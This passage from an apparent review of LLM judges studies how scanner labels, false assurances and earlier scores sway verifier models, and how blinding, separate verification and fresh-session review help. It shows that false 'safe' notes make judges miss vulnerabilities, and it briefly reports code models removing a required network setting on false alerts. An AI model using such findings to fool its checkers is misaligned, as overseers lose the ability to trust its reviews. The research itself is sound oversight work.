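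Brown and colleagues found the opposite pattern on four of their five datasets, where false notes of failure did more damage than false notes of success. The specificity of the notes may explain the difference, though neither experiment varied it. A judge can refute "this access has no range check" by finding the check, but no single observation refutes "the agent left some requirements unmet".

### Flagging more code or telling good from bad

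Shahriar and colleagues gave their judges even less to check. Besides the wording changes described earlier, they added one line stating, without giving reasons, that an automated analysis had marked the function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". They tested 435 vulnerable functions and the fixed version of each with each label and with no label.

A label can affect a judge in two ways. It can make the judge more or less willing to flag any function, in which case detection and false alarms move together. Or it can change the judge's ability to tell vulnerable functions from sound ones, in which case the two rates move apart or closer together for some other reason than a general change in willingness. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′:

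d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A judge that guesses has a d′ of 0. Detecting 69 per cent of flaws with 31 per cent false alarms gives a d′ of about 1. Each cell below shows detection, then false alarms, with d′ (calculated from the two rates) in brackets.

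| Judge | No label | "SAFE" | "VULNERABLE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 52% / 49% (0.07) | 28% / 23% (0.16) | 69% / 68% (0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 63% (0.27) | 61% / 51% (0.25) | 89% / 84% (0.26) |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% / 86% (0.21) | 90% / 89% (0.10) | 81% / 78% (0.12) |

Sonnet 4.6 detected 28 percentage points more of the flaws with the "VULNERABLE" label than with the other label, but its d′, which measures how well it tells flawed code from sound code, hardly changed. Its detection and false-alarm rates are closer together with the "VULNERABLE" label only because both are nearer 100 per cent. GPT-5.2 flagged less code with that label. Its d′ was lower with either label than without one, but the difference could be chance. All three judges were close to guessing even without a label, so a more capable judge might react differently. Across all eight judges, the choice of label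 changed detection by about 20 points for flaws that require following a program's state and by about 13 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that the judges weren't using the labels sensibly. A "VULNERABLE" label could justify a closer look, but that shouldn't raise false alarms, because a closer look at sound code should find nothing. This argument is persuasive for a judge that can tell from reading the code whether it is vulnerable. But a judge that is still unsure after reading should flag more functions if it treats the label as usually right. The labels in this experiment carried no information, because every function received both labels, but the judges could not have detected that.

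Liu and Gao think that specific, checkable claims do more than change a judge's willingness to flag. If that were the only effect, they reason, false assurances and false alarms would move verdicts equally far towards what they claim. They measure the difference as

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

with the first bracket measured on vulnerable functions and the second on fixed ones. The average was 0.16 for the seven additional models, and it was positive for six of them. They had recorded this prediction before running those models.

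That establishes the asymmetry, but not that judges are better at telling vulnerable functions from fixed ones after an alarm. An assurance could influence judges more than an alarm does. A false alarm can also backfire without any careful checking. GPT-5.2, for example, flagged fewer functions of both kinds when given the "VULNERABLE" label. Liu and Gao gave false alarms only for fixed functions, so it's unclear from their data whether the same alarms would also have made judges miss real flaws. Adding a false alarm about a harmless operation to a vulnerable function would test this.

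### When to follow a lead

How much a judge should trust a tool depends on how often the tool misses flaws and how often it flags sound code. Suppose one function in five is flawed, and a scanner flags 60 per cent of flawed functions and 20 per cent of sound ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the chance of a flaw from 20 to 43 per cent. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the chance to 11 per cent. The judge has good reason to start with the flagged functions, but 40 per cent of the flawed functions are not flagged.

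Suppose the judge finds 70 per cent of the flaws in whatever it inspects. It then finds 42 per cent of all flaws if it inspects only the flagged functions, and 70 per cent if it inspects everything. Inspecting only the flagged functions takes 28 per cent of the work, so it may be worthwhile where time is short and a missed flaw would do little harm. But making the scanner more accurate doesn't help with a type of flaw it never looks for. The investigators had roughly this problem with Petri's summaries.

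*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports both problems in models that write code rather than judge it. About half of the analyser's alerts on working programs were false alarms, but the models tended to act on them. In 79 of 83 cases on one benchmark, they removed a network setting that the task required, despite instructions to put the task first. Flaws that the analyser couldn't detect stayed in the code because no other step checked for them.

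Letting a model dismiss warnings can also make it miss real bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) used 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. Systems in which a language model made the final decision were 2 to 5.5 points more accurate than one in which formal program analysis did, but they missed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs. Because four in five warnings were false, a judge could raise its accuracy by dismissing more warnings, even if some of them were real.

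A developer using an investigator like the one in *AuditBench* could run some agents with the other tool's report and some without, then pool their guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the two groups were good at detecting different behaviours, but didn't test pooling the guesses.

### Checking the tool's claims separately

When the danger is that a claim is false, the judge needs to check it. Liu and Gao first tried changing the audit prompt to present each assurance as something "to verify", which raised DeepSeek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64 to 82 per cent. On new functions, the same change raised detection only from 38 to 45 per cent, which could be due to chance. They had picked the best of four prompts using the same functions they measured it on, which probably exaggerated the first result.

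Deleting the assurances didn't help either. Detection stayed about the same when the assurances were false and fell by 10 points when they were true. Even an assurance that a check exists indicates which operation is risky, and deleting it may remove that clue.

A separate call that compared each claim with the code before the audit began worked better. The judge then received the confirmed claims and a list of those the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, with the method fixed in advance, DeepSeek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54 to 66 per cent, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen-plus improved from 78 to 84 per cent, which could be due to chance. In earlier trials, hiding the refuted claims from the judge helped about half as much as showing them marked as contradicted.

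Liu and Gao also had the judge give a verdict before seeing the notes, much like the arrangement suggested earlier for expert opinions. The judge had to keep that verdict unless a note it had confirmed in the code gave it a concrete reason to change. In development trials with DeepSeek-chat, this was the only method that made true notes useful, raising accuracy by 5 points when the judge saw all of them. It raised detection under false assurances by about the same amount, less than half the gain from separate checking in those trials. An early verdict can only preserve a correct answer the judge reached without notes, and DeepSeek-chat without notes found just 45 per cent of the vulnerable functions in the main experiment.

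## Verifiers that do not see the answer or the earlier discussion

Asking a judge for its verdict before it sees a scanner's notes is a mild form of blinding, a method that scientists and forensic examiners developed to keep their expectations from biasing their work. Physicists who measure a known constant know roughly what value to expect. They hunt for mistakes if the first result looks odd, but may stop looking if it looks right. In a blind analysis, software adds a secret number to the result, and the physicists remove it only after they have made their final choices about which data to discard and which corrections to apply.

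Forensic examiners have a similar problem with ambiguous evidence. A DNA sample from a crime scene may be faint or come from several people. An examiner who knows the suspect's profile may treat a weak signal as real if it matches the profile and as noise if it doesn't. In 2008, a group of researchers proposed sequential unmasking for DNA work, in which the examiner interprets the crime-scene sample and writes down the findings before seeing the suspect's profile.

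The examiner eventually has to see the profile to declare a match. A judge likewise has to see the answer at some point, so blinding usually means delaying information or giving it to a different model.

### What a developer can hide

A developer can hide several things from a model that checks work:

- the proposed answer, so that the checker looks up or works out the facts for itself
- an earlier verdict or score
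- the author's reasoning, which may make a wrong answer look sound
- the conversation that produced the work, including the original request

The case for hiding earlier scores is strong. Besides the labelling task described earlier, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight judges score 20 fixed texts out of 5, with or without a note giving a previous attempt's score. That score was random and always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the note was included. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.7 points, and it passed 22 percentage points fewer texts. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce the effect, though it was tested with only one judge on one task. Hiding these scores would have lost no information because they were random, whereas a real earlier score usually carries some.

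Hiding the author's name may matter less than hiding the answer or the earlier discussion. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), seven judges committed to their scores before learning which of three models had written the answers. Revealing the name barely changed scores on factual questions but shifted them on geopolitically sensitive ones. A judge might also recognise the author from its style.

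### Chain-of-Verification

The best-known test of hiding an answer comes from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Their model checked and corrected its own drafts instead of judging another system's work, so applying the results to judges is an inference. The method has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer. In one example, the question asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton.
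2. It reads the draft and writes checking questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions (Chicago).
4. It revises the draft to fit the new answers.

The versions differ in what the model's context contains at the third step. The joint version keeps the draft in context. The two-step version puts all the questions in a separate prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, which contains neither the draft nor the model's other answers. The model was Llama 65B, without search.

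| Task and measure | No checking | Joint (draft visible) | Two-step (draft hidden) | Factored (draft hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Wikidata, share of items correct | 17% | 29% | 36% | 32% |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories, share of items correct | 12% | 15% | 21% | 22% |
| Questions with several answers, F1 | 39% | 46% | – | 48% |
| Biographies, factual accuracy score | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 |

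Hiding the draft helped on all four tasks, by between 2 and 7 points, but on three of them adding the checking questions helped more. The two-step version's score on the category lists is given as 21 per cent correct, but its item counts imply 49 per cent, so one of those figures is probably a misprint.

The method works because the model can often answer a separate question correctly about a fact it got wrong in its draft. Only about 17 per cent of the names in its Wikidata lists were right, but it answered about 70 per cent of the individual checking questions correctly. When the draft is in its context, the model tends to repeat the draft's mistakes.

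Blinding can't cover the whole process, because the model has to see the draft to check new answers against it. For the biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues added a prompt asking the model to make this comparison and mark any inconsistency. This raised the score from 63.7 to 71.4, a larger gain than hiding the draft had produced.

Llama 65B is an old model that was not trained to follow instructions. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) still uses the factored version as a baseline for mathematics, because it stops the model from repeating its original reasoning. But newer models may gain less from an extra check. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of those from Qwen3, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

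### Reviewing in a fresh session

After a model writes code, a developer can ask it for a review in the same conversation or in a new one. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared the two. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. One planted error made a program count Saturdays as business days. The same model then reviewed the work under four conditions, three times each. The reviewers acted as judges because they returned a critique, though they didn't have to pass or fail the work.

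Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors it finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Subagent in a new session | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
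| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat the second review in the same session, but its lead over the other two could be due to chance. Even its lead over the second review depends heavily on the first run, where the scores were 37.2 and 18.7 per cent, and the two were level by the third run.

The paper's first version reported a lead over all three alternatives. Song later found that, in one run of the first same-session review, 92 per cent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Those findings may not have been raw model output, so the revised paper excludes that run. Including it would have made all three leads statistically significant.

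Song concludes that a second review should take place in a fresh session. But the reviewer in the fresh session had no earlier review to read, so it was doing a first review. In the original session, the reviewer could see the whole conversation, and its first review was nearly as good. The conversation may therefore have done little harm, and the second review in that session may have been worse because the reviewer could see the first, much as the judges in the scoring experiment did worse when they saw an earlier score. Showing the first review to a reviewer in a fresh session would help separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the earlier review.

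The reviews also differed in language, which complicates the comparison. The fresh sessions often wrote theirs in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean. The program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, which may have put the fresh sessions at a disadvantage. But the model may also review better in English, which would have helped them.

In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same work to reviewer models from other developers, with and without the original request. Hiding the request raised F1 from 24.0 to 27.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 26.8 to 29.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made no difference for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test whether these changes could be due to chance, and Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as zero.

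### Separating the verifier from the author

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes prover-verifier deliberation, a method that separates answering from verifying without hiding the answer. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its choice with three to five claims. A second model, the verifier, sees the answer and the written argument but not the prover's private reasoning. It accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. If the verifier accepts an answer that the prover never changed, the system reports that answer with high confidence.

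They tested whether a separate verifier helps by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 both make the argument and verify it in a single call. Without an instruction to raise at least one challenge, it always accepted its own argument. The table compares the version with that instruction against using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a separate verifier, on 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Verifier | Answers reported with high confidence | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of the rest | Gap |
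|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, same call, must challenge | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 14 points |
| Haiku 4.5, separate, may accept at once | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 32 points |
| Haiku 4.5, separate, must challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 29 points |

A wide gap means that the verdict separates right answers from wrong ones well. Sedoc and colleagues report that putting both roles in one call narrowed the gap from 29 to 14 points but left the accuracy of the accepted answers at 84 per cent. These comparisons use different baselines. The 29-point gap comes from the separate verifier that had to raise a challenge, and 89.9 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. Compared with that verifier, the single call also lowered the accuracy of accepted answers by about six points. With 198 questions, both differences could still be due to chance.

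Besides using a separate session, the experiment changed the model and used about six calls per question instead of one. Having Sonnet check Sonnet in a separate session would have shown the effect of separation alone.

Separation doesn't help a verifier that lacks the necessary knowledge. On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted were right 15 per cent of the time, about 7 percentage points less often than the ones it didn't accept.

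### Answering the question first

A judge can also work out its own answer before looking at the one it has to evaluate. This makes sense if models are better at solving problems than at checking solutions. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that this is often true for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions.

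People use a version of this strategy when they supervise a model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, re-examined an experiment in which people who could talk to a language model answered more questions correctly than people alone or the model alone. On a test of factual knowledge, people did best when they didn't consult the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest.

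That strategy can raise accuracy without detecting many of the model's mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70 per cent right whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 82 right, but the person catches only 12 of the model's 30 mistakes. If a better model makes mistakes only on questions the person can't answer, the person catches none.

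In their main experiment, 106 freelancers answered two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They first gave a probability for each answer. Then they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, revised their probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

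The group with research questions got 73 per cent right and the other group 74 per cent, so neither did better than someone who always agreed with GPT-4. On average, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. For the items GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

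Committing to a probability first didn't protect these participants, probably because they had only a weak opinion to commit to. Their average first estimate was equivalent to about 54 per cent confidence in the right answer, barely above chance. A forensic examiner who writes down findings first has a firmer basis for them, having already examined the sample.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, but no group did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer. A blinded group would have shown how much the answer influenced the research. Some increase in confidence was also reasonable, because GPT-4's answers were usually right and finding no contradiction is some evidence, though weak, that an answer is correct.

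### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge that answers the question first anchors on its own answer instead of the one it is judging. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges answer questions and then evaluate weaker models' answers. Without their own answers as references, the judges overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. Giving each judge its own answer tied its verdicts more closely to whether it could answer the question, raising the correlation by an average of 0.35. This helps when the judge's answer is right, but when it is wrong, the judge evaluates other answers against an incorrect reference.

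Suppose a judge answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and rejects any answer that differs from its own. If its chance of error is the same whether the author was right or wrong, it will reject 20 per cent of correct answers. It will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Song cites research in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. At that rate, the judge would accept 12 per cent of wrong answers (0.2 × 0.6).

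The result is much worse if the judge and the author are the same model, because they will tend to fail on the same questions. If the judge also fails on 70 per cent of the questions the author got wrong, it will accept 42 per cent of the wrong answers (0.7 × 0.6). It will treat each match as independent support, even though both answers came from the same model.

Lu and colleagues found signs of this shared weakness even though their verifiers saw only the problem and the solution. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or a related model, and slightly less likely to accept them from an unrelated one. Models gained the least from checking their own solutions. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are hard for anyone to spot.

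Song's follow-up also suggests that switching to a different model changes a review's findings more than starting a fresh session does. Two fresh sessions with Opus 4.6 shared 52 per cent of their findings, and a fresh session and a same-session review shared 60 per cent. Opus and the other developers' models shared only 37 to 46 per cent. A fresh review by Opus combined with one by GPT-5.4 caught 57 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 43 per cent for two fresh reviews by Opus. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

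Telling a judge to answer first is weaker than hiding the answers it will judge. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) gives an example in which the judge has to solve the question independently and then compare two assistants' answers with its own. The same prompt contains both answers, so they can influence the judge's solution. A developer who wants an independent answer has to ask for it in a separate call that leaves out the assistants' answers.

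### Leaks and lost context

Even if the model that answers the checking questions can't see the draft, the model that writes them can, and its wording can reveal the draft's claim, as when it asks "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" instead of "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" On the category lists, Dhuliawala and colleagues found that hiding the draft raised the share of correct items by 7 percentage points with open questions but by only 4 with yes-or-no questions. The lists contained only about a hundred items in total, so that difference is weak evidence. They also give examples in which ChatGPT agreed with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

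Even open questions will miss what the draft left out if every question comes from a claim in the draft. And if the model has learned a falsehood, it may give the same wrong answer without seeing the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this criticism of Chain-of-Verification and recommends combining the method with retrieved documents.

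Blinding can also remove information that the judge needs. A judge that never sees the request for a poem of at least 350 words can't know that 321 is too few. Song's reviewers did no better when they saw the original request, but many of the planted errors, such as the Saturdays, were visible in the work itself. A test with more violations of specific instructions could easily have favoured the reviewers who saw the request. Brown and colleagues prefer to teach judges to weigh a reviewer's note rather than hide it, partly because hiding it removes useful context.

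### Blinding the model that writes the queries

Blinding may be most useful when a tool-using judge chooses its query. The GPT-5.6 search agents lost accuracy mainly because they searched for the wrong name the user had given them, which a model that had never seen the name couldn't have done.

TALE partly works this way, since the proposed answer influences only its follow-up queries, much as in sequential unmasking. But the paper measures the benefit of searching as a whole, not the benefit of hiding the answer from the first query.

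*OpenSkill* (2026), a system that builds reusable skills for agents, has a model write tests in a fresh session where it can open the output files but can't see the skill author's conversation, reasoning or code. The model works out the expected values from the inputs and the task's rules, or from facts the system has looked up. This is stricter than writing unit tests from a specification alone, because it also hides the discussion. In later rounds, though, the test writer receives its own previous tests and a list of what failed, so its first impression can still shape what it checks next.

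The tests in *OpenSkill* guide the improvement of a skill and aren't part of a judge's investigation. No experiment appears to have compared the same tool-using judge with and without a blinded query writer. Such an experiment could give two query writers the same mix of true and false claims, show the proposed answer to only one of them, and pass both sets of results to the same judge. Some claims would still need a second, unblinded query. To find out whether a cited article exists, for example, the judge has to search for its title.
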